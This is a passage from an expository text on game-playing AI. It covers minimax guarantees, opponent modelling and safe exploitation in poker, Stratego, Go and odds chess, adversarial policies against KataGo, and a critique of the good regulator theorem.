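A second program reached a similar level in Generals.io, an online strategy game with a different kind of hidden information. Two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's base. They see only their own territory and the squares next to it, but a public scoreboard shows the size of each player's army and territory.

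Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors. It played only against its current self and learned only from wins and losses, without human games or rewards for intermediate goals. They then entered it in the game's public rankings for two months without further training. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

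The agent's inputs include running totals of the opponent's army and territory over the last 512 turns. Straka and colleagues explain that these help it infer what the opponent is doing out of sight. For example, an opponent whose territory stops growing while its army increases may be preparing an attack. Because the totals describe the actual opponent, the agent might also use them to recognise an aggressive or cautious player and adjust during the game. The match results cannot rule this out. However, the agent could only adjust in ways it had learned by playing copies of itself, and it would have to start over in the next game.

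The version that played in public used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand training steps. At the end of training, this averaged network was 32 Elo points stronger than the final network. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average keeps useful responses to styles of play that the latest network no longer encounters in training. Regret matching's average strategy is also more reliable than its current one, but its convergence result does not apply here because averaging a network's weights differs from averaging its strategies.

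Because the players start on equal terms, a minimax strategy would win at least half its games on average, counting a draw as half a win. The agent won 74 percent of its games against the player the community regards as the best of all time. This far exceeds what a minimax strategy guarantees, but an opponent with a very different style might still beat the agent more than half the time.

### DeepNash and Pluribus

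Earlier programs had also done well without adapting. DeepNash, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, played Stratego by drawing each move directly from its network's probabilities. It did not search and had no separate component for estimating the hidden pieces, although its network may have encoded such estimates internally.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon. Sokota and colleagues, who built the rival program Ataraxos, argue that this result overstates DeepNash's strength because most top players had left the site, and those who remained did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. DeepNash's record at the 2023 world championship supports their argument. It won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced, including Niemeijer. DeepNash's weaker results do not show that Stratego programs need beliefs, since Ataraxos also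 had a much more efficient training method. Even without search, the Barrage version of Ataraxos beat three of the world's top four players.

Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced in 2019, played six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It computed a basic strategy through self-play and improved it by searching during the game. In 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. Its search let each simulated opponent choose between four ways of continuing: the basic strategy and versions of it that favoured folding, calling or raising. This accounted for some variety in how opponents might play, but Pluribus did not estimate which style a particular professional preferred.

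The minimax theorem gives no guarantee for six-player games, so Pluribus's success shows that a strategy learned without a policy model of the actual opponents can work well even without one. That success also depends on the game and the opponents. Poker players rarely gain much by cooperating, and the rules forbid them to collude. In the pointing game with Ann, Bob and Cy, by contrast, the outcome depends entirely on which two players pair up.

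### Poker programs that solve a simplified game

A program can perform well against many opponents and still have a very poor worst case. Until DeepStack, the leading programs for two-player no-limit hold'em simplified the game. Their designers grouped similar hands, allowed only a few bet sizes, and computed a near-equilibrium strategy for the smaller game. During a match, the program treated each real situation as the most similar one in the smaller game.

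The king-and-jack game shows how this can fail. Suppose the rules also allow a $5 bet, but the caller's program has a strategy only for bets of $1 and $10. If it treats a $5 bet as a $10 bet, it calls one time in four. The bettor can then bet $10 with kings, for an average of $3.50, and $5 with jacks, for an average of

1/4 × (−6) + 3/4 × 1 = −$0.75

This comes to about $1.38 a hand, compared with the 75 cents a minimax caller would lose. If the program instead treats a $5 bet as a $1 bet, it always calls. The bettor can then bet $5 with kings and $1 with jacks, and win an average of $2 a hand. The program's strategy is a perfect minimax strategy for the game its designers solved, but the guarantee covers only opponents who make the bets that game allows.

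Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling devised a method called *local best response* to measure this weakness in full-sized poker. The method uses the program's known strategy to calculate how likely the program is to hold each hand. It then chooses the action that would earn the most if neither player bet again. Since the method considers only simple plans, its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

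Moravčík and colleagues report that four programs built on simplified games lost more than three big blinds per hand to this method. Folding every hand would have lost them only 0.75 big blinds per hand, about a quarter as much, because the two players take turns paying the big blind and a small blind of half that size. Yet programs of this kind had won competitions, because their opponents did not have access to their strategies and did not search for weaknesses in them.

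*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can favour brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' flaws but are easy to exploit themselves. It therefore tests agents against an exact best response, which it calculates by linear programming. Games like Stratego and no-limit hold'em are much too large for this calculation, so researchers have to search for a strong attack and can never be sure they have found the strongest one.

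### Adversarial policies in Go

In Go, both players see the whole board and take turns, so a minimax strategy does not need to randomise. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned through self-play and plays far better than any human under ordinary conditions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an *adversarial policy*, a strategy designed to make one particular opponent play badly. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo.

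If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1, and each player is equally likely to play black or white, the value of the game is 0. Losing 97 percent of games gives KataGo an average score of −0.94, so its exploitability was at least 0.94. The maximum is 1, which is the exploitability of a matching-pennies player who always shows heads.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that human amateurs can beat it. It wins against KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. Go players capture stones by surrounding them, and KataGo fails to recognise that its ring is in danger until the adversary captures it. Wang and colleagues found that the attack also worked on other Go programs without further training, and that human experts could learn to carry it out unaided.

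Unlike KataGo, the adversary needs a policy model of its opponent. It trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, and when its search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it uses KataGo's own network to predict the reply. The prediction is imperfect because KataGo also searches before it moves. Local best response also needs a model of its opponent, and it starts from the poker program's exact strategy.

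Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions from known attacks to its training. The researchers themselves tried nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to resist an adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new version. They also built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design was to blame. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The amount of search is the number of *visits*, or steps of look-ahead, that the program makes before each move:

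| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different adversaries, so they do not show how extra search affects any one attack. The researchers estimate that 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level. The 91 percent result came from a new attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The other results came from variations on the ring.

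The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat nearly all the earlier adversaries in most games. The new adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. But training this adversary took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defended program. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, but that none of their defences could withstand an adversary trained to overcome it.

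### Why the guarantee did not carry over

These failures are consistent with the minimax theorem. If the value of a game is 0, a strategy that loses 97 percent of its games to one opponent is not a minimax strategy, however well it does against others. A simplified poker game leaves some opponents out of the worst-case calculation, and self-play trains a network only on the opponents and positions that its own copies produce.

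Self-play is a plausible cause of KataGo's weakness, but researchers have not established it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training against a single opponent with the same strength and approach discourages a program from exploring unusual positions. A copy of KataGo misjudges rings in the same way, so it has no reason to use one as a trap. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the original type of network is not the cause, though deep learning more generally might be. If self-play is responsible, the program needed a better range of *simulated* opponents. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest methods that train against a varied population, as well as the method behind DeepNash.

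The attacks also don't show that KataGo needed a policy model of its adversary. Amateurs beat the adversary by playing ordinary sound Go, and Tseng and colleagues note that novices can easily learn to defend against the ring attack. KataGo couldn't accurately judge when a ring of stones is in danger, which depends on the rules of Go and not on the opponent's habits.

Adapting to the opponent could still have reduced the losses. A fixed program that loses to a trick will keep losing to it, whereas a human would probably try something else after a few defeats. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that update a program while an adversary is learning to attack it. A simpler method would be to use Exp3 before each game to choose either KataGo or a second program without the same weakness. If the adversary kept using the same attack, Exp3 would gradually shift to the second program based only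 on wins and losses, without predicting the adversary's moves.

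## What a model of a weak opponent gains and risks

Ataraxos and similar programs ignore the habits of the particular opponents they beat. A player who learns those habits can earn more than the value of the game, but may have to give up part of the minimax guarantee. Kuhn poker is small enough to calculate both the gain and the risk exactly.

### One mistake in Kuhn poker

The mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced this game in 1950. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one of three cards: a jack, a queen or a king. The first player checks or bets another chip. The second player can call or fold after a bet, and check or bet after a check. If the second player bets, the first player calls or folds. When nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

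The value of the game to the first player is −1/18 of a chip per hand. The first player has many minimax strategies, which differ in a number a between 0 and 1/3:

- with a jack, bet with probability a, and otherwise check and fold to a bet
- with a queen, check, and call a bet with probability a + 1/3
- with a king, bet with probability 3a, and otherwise check and call a bet

The second player has only one equilibrium strategy. It always bets or calls with a king, calls a bet a third of the time with a queen, and bets a third of the time with a jack after a check. Otherwise it checks or folds.

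Suppose the second player follows this strategy except that it calls every bet with a jack. A jack never wins a showdown, so each of these calls costs it an extra chip. Under a minimax strategy, the first player collects that chip only when it bets a king against a jack. The players receive those cards in one deal out of six, so the first player earns an average of

−1/18 + 1/6 × 3a = −1/18 + a/2

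This is −1/18 when a = 0 and 1/9 when a = 1/3. Equilibrium play therefore profits from some mistakes without any information about the opponent, but which mistakes it profits from depends on the equilibrium. If the second player's only mistake is instead to bet every queen after a check, a = 0 earns 1/9 and a = 1/3 earns −1/18, because that bet loses an extra chip only when the first player has checked a king.

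The best response to the opponent who calls with jacks earns more than any minimax strategy. With a king, the first player wins an average of 5/3 chips by betting and 7/6 by checking. With a queen, the player breaks even by betting, winning two chips from a jack and losing two to a king. Checking the queen loses an average of 1/3 of a chip. With a jack, the player loses one chip on average by either betting or checking and folding. Betting kings and queens therefore earns an average of (5/3 + 0 − 1)/3 = 2/9 of a chip per hand.

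If the first player also checks and folds every jack, an opponent who knows this can call with kings and fold everything else. Over the six possible deals, the first player wins one chip three times, loses one chip twice and loses two chips once, for an average of −1/6 chip per deal. The first player can raise this guaranteed average without earning any less from the weak opponent. Betting one jack in three raises it to −1/9, because an opponent with a queen no longer gains by folding.

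| First player's strategy | Average against the opponent who calls with jacks | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax with a = 0 | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| Minimax with a = 1/3 | 1/9 | −1/18 |
| Bet kings and queens, never jacks | 2/9 | −1/6 |
| Bet kings, queens and one jack in three | 2/9 | −1/9 |

### Estimating the opponent's strategy

In practice, the first player would have to discover the opponent's mistake. Ganzfried and Sun describe the standard Bayesian method. The player counts how often the opponent takes each action in each situation, starting from small counts that represent its expectations before play, called a *Dirichlet prior*. The estimated probability of an action is its share of the counts for that situation. They also prove that the player can respond to the average of the strategies it considers possible, weighted by how likely each one is, because its expected payoff is the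 same as when it considers each strategy separately and averages the payoffs with those weights.

In the king-and-jack game, suppose the caller starts with one imaginary $10 bet and one imaginary $1 bet for each card. It then sees the bettor bet $10 with eight of eight kings and two of eight jacks. The caller estimates that the bettor bets $10 with probability (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.9 when holding a king and (2 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.3 when holding a jack. By Bayes' rule, the next $10 bet comes from a king with probability 0.9/1.2 = 3/4. This is above 6/11, so the caller should fold.

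The method fails if the cards stay hidden. Suppose the caller knows only that the bettor bets $10 in 60 percent of hands. The caller should fold if the bettor is betting every king and a fifth of its jacks, but call if it is betting 60 percent of each. Both strategies bet equally often, so watching more hands without seeing any cards can't distinguish them, and the decision depends on the caller's prior. Ganzfried and Sun developed an exact algorithm for updating such a prior, where earlier methods relied on approximations. The caller can also see more cards by calling more often, but it has to pay for those calls.

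A model of the opponent may be wrong for several reasons. The opponent may improve, adapt, or play one way at first to mislead the player. A short match may give an unrepresentative sample, and the opponent's strategy may not fit the form the model assumes. Small errors are not very dangerous. If the opponent has N actions, no payoff is larger than M, and every estimated probability is within δ of the truth, then the player's expected payoff is off by at most N × M × δ. Large losses come from models that are badly wrong, or that were right until the opponent changed.

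Even an accurate model can mislead if the opponent's behaviour depends on the player's strategy. Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, study opponents who make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, a pattern that describes human play well. When the player changes its strategy to exploit a mistake, the seriousness of the mistake changes, and so does its frequency. The researchers prove that in some zero-sum games, a strategy can be a best response to the behaviour it produces in such an opponent and still earn less than the equilibrium strategy. To do better, the player has to anticipate the opponent's reaction. In games with several moves and hidden information, finding the best strategy of this kind is NP-hard, which means computer scientists know of no efficient method and doubt that one exists.

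### Restricted Nash response

Michael Johanson and colleagues proposed *restricted Nash response* in 2007 as a compromise between trusting a model and ignoring it. The player assumes that the model is right with probability p, and that otherwise the opponent can do anything. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, explain how to compute the response. The program adds a hidden random event to the start of the game. With probability p, the event forces the opponent to follow the model, and with probability 1 − p it leaves the opponent free. The player can't observe the event, so it needs one strategy for both cases. The program then solves this modified game for an equilibrium. In effect, the player chooses the strategy x that maximises

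p × (payoff of x against the model) + (1 − p) × (guarantee of x)

In Kuhn poker, suppose the model is the opponent who calls with jacks. For any confidence p in the model between 0 and 1/3, the response is the minimax strategy with a = 1/3, so even slight confidence is enough to choose the better equilibrium. Betting queens as well earns an extra 1/9 against the model and lowers the guarantee by 1/18, which is worthwhile when p/9 > (1 − p)/18, or p > 1/3. For p from 1/3 to 1, the response is to bet kings, queens and one jack in three. This earns as much from the weak opponent as the strategy that never bets jacks, but its exploitability is 1/18 instead of 1/9.

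Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, equivalently describes the method as finding, for any p, the best reply to the model among all strategies whose exploitability is below some limit. Raising p raises the limit.

According to Ganzfried and Sun, responses with p = 0.95 or 0.99 in the 2007 Texas hold'em experiments could earn nearly as much as a full best response, with a much better worst case. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured the trade-off in a version of Leduc Hold'em. Against a player who called far too often, a response with p = 0.5 earned 46 percent of the best response's profit with 6 percent of its exploitability.

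A restricted response is much less exploitable than a random choice between an equilibrium strategy and a best response. When Li and Huang compared the two with p = 0.5 and the same way of estimating the opponent's strategy, the random choice was exploitable for up to 2.04 chips per hand and the restricted response for about 0.15. A best response to a nearly perfect opponent can be especially exploitable, because many actions earn almost the same amount against that opponent and tiny differences lead the player to an extreme strategy. The most exploitable response in their comparison, at 3.01 chips per hand, was the best response to their mildest opponent.

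### Gifts

A restricted response above the p = 1/3 threshold in Kuhn poker still risks earning less than v. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2015 that a player can sometimes use a model and still secure at least v per hand on average over a whole match, although they had earlier conjectured that this was impossible. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that whether a player can do this depends on whether the opponent gives *gifts*. A gift is an opponent's strategy against which at least one of the player's minimax strategies earns more than v. The player can then risk what the opponent has already given away.

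Calling with jacks is a gift in Kuhn poker because the minimax strategy with a = 1/3 earns 1/9 against it. Always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors is not a gift, since the only minimax strategy earns 0 against every opponent. A safe player therefore can't profit from someone who has played rock forty times. Lucky wins are not gifts either, because they don't raise the player's expected payoff.

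One of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms works as follows when the players reveal their cards after each hand:

1. Start a gift count k at 0.
2. Compute a best response to the current policy model. Play it if its exploitability is at most k, and otherwise play a minimax strategy.
3. After the hand, consider every opponent strategy that would have made the observed moves with the revealed card. Find the least that the player's own strategy could expect to earn against any of them, subtract v, and add the result to k.

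Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker starts with a = 1/3 and sees the opponent call with a jack. Anyone who makes this call gives up at least 1/6 of a chip per hand on average against that strategy, so k rises to 1/6. That is enough for the player to bet kings, queens and one jack in three, a strategy with an exploitability of 1/18. Each hand without a mistake lowers k by 1/18, so the player can continue for at least three hands. Another call with a jack adds 5/18, because the player is betting queens as well as kings. This opponent makes such a call in one hand out of three on average, so k tends to rise. If the opponent stops making the mistake, k falls to 0 and the player returns to a minimax strategy.

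The count never falls below 0, and each entry is on average no more than the player's real expected gain over v. The player is therefore guaranteed an expected total of at least Tv over T hands, even if the opponent made the early mistakes on purpose.

The player calculates the gift count from the rules, their own strategy and the opponent's moves. The count measures how much the opponent has lost through past mistakes. It doesn't predict the opponent's next move, so it isn't a policy model. The player needs a policy model only to decide how to use the gifts.

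This algorithm requires an exact minimax strategy, which is not available in large games. Jeary and Turrini adapt it by replacing v with the worst-case payoff of the player's starting strategy, so the player risks no more than it would with that strategy.

### How accurate the model has to be

*Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (Goodman and Lucas, 2020) tests the effect of wrong opponent models in Ground War, a simple computer war game in which two armies fight over a map of 8 to 10 connected locations. The experiments use two programs that choose moves by simulating future play. *Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree of possible moves and spends most of its time on the promising ones. *Rolling horizon evolution* makes random changes to a plan of up to four actions and keeps the changes that improve it.

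In one experiment, the real opponent attacked only when it outnumbered the defenders by ten to one. The researchers gave the programs models of the opponent that assumed ratios from one to ten, and ran 2,000 games with each model. Rolling horizon evolution benefited from the model only when the assumed ratio was nine or ten. With a lower ratio, it did worse than when it assumed that the opponent would never move. Tree search benefited from every model against this opponent.

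The researchers then held a tournament for each program against a variety of opponents, with 500 games per pairing. The average win rates were:

| Assumption about the opponent | Rolling horizon evolution | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 57.0% | 53.4% |
| Moves at random | 51.2% | 53.4% |
| Follows one fixed set of rules | 51.1–53.9% | 51.3–51.9% |
| Also uses tree search | Not in the tournament | 54.5% |

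A fixed policy model helped tree search and rolling horizon evolution against opponents it described well, but it lowered the average performance of both programs. Tree search did best when it simulated an opponent that also used tree search. Goodman and Lucas do not fully understand why rolling horizon evolution is so sensitive to errors. They suspected that its long plans were the cause, but shortening the plans to a single action only partly helped. Both programs played at the level of a good novice, and neither corrected its model during the game.

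StratFormer updates its information about the opponent during play. In the second phase of training, Caen and colleagues taught the network to exploit the opponents it had learned to predict. For opponents with an exploitability of at least 0.4 big blinds per hand, the network learned to imitate the best response. For less exploitable opponents, it learned to imitate a mixture of the best response and the equilibrium strategy, with up to 35 percent weight on the equilibrium.

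StratFormer played 9,000 hands against each of 12 new opponents, made by distorting the equilibrium strategy in six ways at two strengths. An equilibrium player received the same cards for comparison. StratFormer earned an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium player. Most of this gain came from one opponent that raised constantly, against which StratFormer earned 0.821 more per hand. The average gain against the other 11 was about 0.04.

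StratFormer earned 0.171 less than the equilibrium player against a moderate version of an opponent that calls too often. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much against a player who rarely folds. They conclude that predicting an opponent accurately isn't enough if the agent doesn't learn the right response. Prediction still seemed to help, since the average gain fell to 0.061 in a smaller test when they reduced the weight on prediction in the second phase of training.

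Caen and colleagues also describe the agent as nearly as safe as equilibrium play, because it earned only 0.05 less than the equilibrium player did against an opponent playing the equilibrium strategy. This is weak evidence of safety. In matching pennies, a player who always shows heads breaks even against an opponent who tosses a coin, yet has the highest possible exploitability. They did not report StratFormer's result against its worst-case opponent.

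Li and Huang's program calculates that worst case before it uses a strategy. It starts with an equilibrium strategy and reviews its opponent at set points in the match:

1. It groups similar situations and counts the opponent's actions in each group.
2. It looks for actions whose frequency differs from equilibrium by more than 10 percentage points, after allowing for chance. The allowance keeps the probability of any false alarm during the match below 5 percent.
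3. It builds a model from the smallest deviations consistent with the evidence.
4. It computes restricted responses to the model, usually raising p by no more than two steps at a time.
5. It calculates each response's exploitability against all possible opponents, and uses the response only if this is within a budget, here 0.15 chips per hand.

A wrong model can therefore reduce the profit, but can't push the expected loss beyond the budget. This is a weaker guarantee than Ganzfried and Sandholm's, since the player may earn up to 0.15 less than v per hand without having received any gifts.

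Li and Huang ran ten matches of 800 hands against each of 24 opponents. Over the last fifth of each match, the program earned an average of 0.209 chips per hand more than v. A best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent would have earned 1.169. A more cautious program, which switched to a full best response only after its winnings confirmed a mistake by the opponent, earned 0.034.

They also tested the program against an opponent that played the best response to the program's current strategy in every hand. Without the budget, the program lost 1.79 chips per hand relative to v. With the budget, its expected loss never exceeded about 0.06 in any hand.

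The main limit on the program's profit was the time it took to confirm mistakes. If an opponent takes an action 28 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, the program needs about 1,000 observations to be sure, but 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each group of situations. In a separate test on 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions, the program found something to exploit in one after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000.

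### Chess without a queen

A model of the opponent's policy is most valuable when minimax play gives no guidance. In chess, a player who starts without a queen should lose to a perfect opponent whatever they do, so a clever trap has the same minimax value as an immediate blunder. The player risks nothing by relying on a model of the opponent's mistakes, because no strategy guarantees anything better than a loss.

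Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program trained through self-play, to win such games against humans. Their first method, *contempt*, adjusts the program's estimated chances of a win, draw or loss for the difference in the players' ratings (Leela Chess Zero, *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, 2023). The first public version, which played without a knight, assumed a rating of 2800 for the human and 3300 for itself (Leela Chess Zero, *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*, 2023). The human's assumed rating is a very simple mental-state model, since it represents the opponent's skill.

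Contempt worked less well when more pieces were missing. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the network seemed to play as if its missing bishops were still on the board. The volunteers therefore trained new networks on games with missing pieces. Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) explains that the training opponent was an engine that imitated strong human play. Playing without a knight, the new network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

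Looking further ahead could make the program *worse*. Ordinary search assumes that the opponent sees as much as the program does, so a deep search finds the answer to every trap and the program stops setting them. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, solved this by limiting the simulated opponent. After the search has examined an opponent's position a set number of times, it stops improving the opponent's choice of move there, while it continues to improve the program's own. The program's win rates without a queen, against the same opponent each time, were:

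| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Limited opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The resulting programs can beat strong players from positions that would normally be hopeless. At a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025, Leela played 31 games without a rook against players with an average rating of 2166, who had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the program won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its performance rating was 2417 against titled players but only 2321 overall. The explanation given there is that the program plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50 percent, so it often accepts an early draw that it could have avoided against a weaker player.

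Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a later blitz challenge in which Leela gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. The first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games would win $300. Several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, succeeded, with a total score of 20 to 14.

These results depend on a model of human players in general. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the program does not study the past games of the person it is playing, although in principle it could. The model would be just as suitable if another human took over mid-game, but much less suitable for a perfect opponent, who would not fall for the traps.

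### What payoffs can replace

A player can exploit some mistakes without predicting anything, for example by using Exp3. In Kuhn poker, the first player could use Exp3 to choose between the minimax strategies with a = 0 and a = 1/3. Both guarantee −1/18, so the player could try both without risking that guarantee, and would come to favour whichever earned more against the current opponent.

Comparing the strategies by their results is slow. Against the opponent who calls with jacks, the two strategies differ by 1/6 of a chip per hand, but the result of a single hand typically varies by more than a chip. The expected difference reaches two standard errors only after about 1,000 hands, split equally between the strategies. A player who uses a = 1/3 and looks at the opponent's cards will see the opponent call a bet with a jack about once every six hands. One such call shows that the opponent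 makes this mistake, although estimating how often requires seeing more calls.

A policy model also lets a player who knows the rules evaluate strategies it has never tried. That player can calculate that betting queens would be profitable before it has bet any, whereas a player who relies on payoffs has to bet queens to find out. This advantage grows in larger games, because a player can't try every strategy, and learning a best response from experience can be extremely slow in the worst case.

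A player can benefit from a policy model without containing it. Leela's training required more games than human grandmasters could have played against it, so it trained against an engine that imitated humans. Those games rewarded moves that worked against human-like play, and the finished network can choose such moves without running that engine. The adversary that beat KataGo, by contrast, still needed its model during the game.

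## What the good regulator theorem proves about games

The good regulator theorem, a result from cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), doesn't cover a player who has to move without seeing the opponent's move. It also proves much less than people usually cite it for, which is that whatever successfully controls a system must be a model of that system. An opponent looks like such a system, so the usual reading seems to contradict the fact that a minimax player can secure the value of a game without a policy model, and that an Exp3 player can do so without even knowing the rules.

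### Ashby's regulation game

W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, presented regulation as a game between a disturbance D and a regulator R. D picks a row of a table. R sees which row it is and picks a column, and wins if the outcome is *a*:

| | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D plays 1 | b | a | c |
| D plays 2 | a | c | b |
| D plays 3 | c | b | a |

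R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Similarly, a good thermostat responds to each change in the weather so that the room stays at the same temperature. Ashby noted that his table of outcomes is identical to the payoff matrix of game theory.

However, the order of moves matters. Suppose R has to choose without seeing D's move, and scores 1 for an *a* and 0 for anything else. Every row and every column contains exactly one *a*, so each player's minimax strategy is to choose uniformly at random, and the value of the game is 1/3. If R sees D's move first, R can guarantee a score of 1.

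Ashby knew that some defences need no information. A tortoise's shell blocks blows and bites without detecting them in advance, whereas a fencer without armour has to watch the opponent closely. His theory of regulation focuses on defences like the fencer's, which depend on information about the attack.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

Fourteen years later, Conant and Ashby (1970) turned this picture into a theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In the theorem, S is what the system does, R is what the regulator does, and Z is the outcome, which S and R determine together. Conant and Ashby call the system the regulator's "opponent". They assume that S follows a fixed probability distribution and describe a regulator by p(R|S), the probability of each action given each thing the system might do.

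A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures unpredictability. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 bits if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes answers the same event s with two actions that lead to different outcomes.
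2. Shift a little probability, after s only, towards the action whose outcome is more common overall. The outcome probabilities become more unequal, which lowers the entropy.
3. The regulator was therefore not optimal after all. So every action that an optimal regulator uses after s must lead to the same outcome.
4. The regulator can then drop all but one of those actions without changing the outcome.

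The simplest optimal regulator's action is therefore a deterministic function of what the system does, R = h(S). Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because its actions are "the system's actions as seen through a mapping". They acknowledge that other regulators may be just as successful, but call them unnecessarily complex. They still conclude that the brain must model its environment. This strong reading is still in use. For example, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites the theorem for the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of the environment it manipulates.

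### A function is not much of a model

The theorem's conclusion requires little of a player, as matching pennies shows. Suppose Odd uncovers its coin first and Even then chooses a side. Even's best policy is to copy Odd, which produces a match every time, so the outcome has an entropy of 0. Even's action is a function of Odd's, so Even is a "model" of Odd in Conant and Ashby's sense. But Even cannot predict Odd's next coin and doesn't need to remember any earlier one.

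Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, makes this criticism in general terms. The function h can be the identity, so a regulator that repeats its input counts as a model of a system of any complexity. A constant function would also count. If one column of Ashby's table contained only *a*, R could choose that column every time without looking at D's move. The theorem shows that a regulator that can see the system's state does not need to randomise, which is a fact about its policy, not its internal structure.

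Entropy is also a poor measure of success in a game. If Even always shows the opposite of Odd's coin, the entropy is again 0, although Even loses every round. Conant and Ashby mention that very different sets of outcomes can have the same minimal entropy, but leave this case out of the proof.

Wentworth replaces the goal of low entropy with high expected payoff, and lets the regulator see only some evidence X about the state S. The simplest optimal regulator's action is then a function of P(S|X), the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the possible states. This still shows only that the regulator acts as if it calculated those probabilities, since a table of actions for each value of X could produce the same behaviour.

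### Choosing without seeing the coin

In ordinary matching pennies, Even chooses without seeing Odd's coin, and the proof no longer works. Step 2 changes the regulator's behaviour after one event only, but Even cannot do one thing when Odd has shown heads and another when Odd has shown tails. Its probabilities have to be the same in both cases. The results for several pairs of strategies are:

| Odd | Even | Chance of a match | Entropy (bits) |
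|---|---|---|---|
| Heads six times in ten | Always heads | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| Heads six times in ten | Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always tails | Always heads | 0 | 0 |
| Always tails | Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 1 |

Even's minimax strategy produces 1 bit of entropy against every opponent, the maximum for two outcomes, so it is the worst possible regulator by Conant and Ashby's measure. They would remove its randomness as needless complexity, but that randomness protects Even.

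The assumption that S has a fixed distribution is also a problem in games. Conant and Ashby allow the distribution to change slowly, with the best h changing with it, but an opponent can change its strategy as soon as it works out the player's.

Tossing a coin does keep Even's *expected* payoff constant at zero, whatever Odd does, so the strategy is more like the tortoise's shell than the fencer. To do better, Even would need information. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) studies a similar task, matching a fair binary challenge, and states that no response chosen independently of the challenge succeeds more than half the time. This limit disappears if the challenges are predictable. Even could therefore win more than half the time with a policy model of a predictable Odd, but seeing Odd's coin first would also work.

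Chess and Go are closer to Ashby's game, because each player sees the opponent's move before replying. A minimax strategy that maps positions to moves meets Conant and Ashby's definition of a model, but so would an enormous table of replies.

### When a regulator has to keep information

Wentworth's repair changes the problem so that the regulator really does have to store something like a model. The regulator receives some evidence, keeps a summary of it, and later receives more information that determines which decision it faces. It must store the probabilities P(S|X), in some encoding, under four conditions:

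- It makes the decisions with the highest expected payoff.
- Its information arrives in stages, so it has to remember the early part.
- Memory is costly, so it stores as little as it can without losing any payoff.
- The later information can present it with many different decisions. For any two different sets of probabilities, at least one possible decision has a different best answer.

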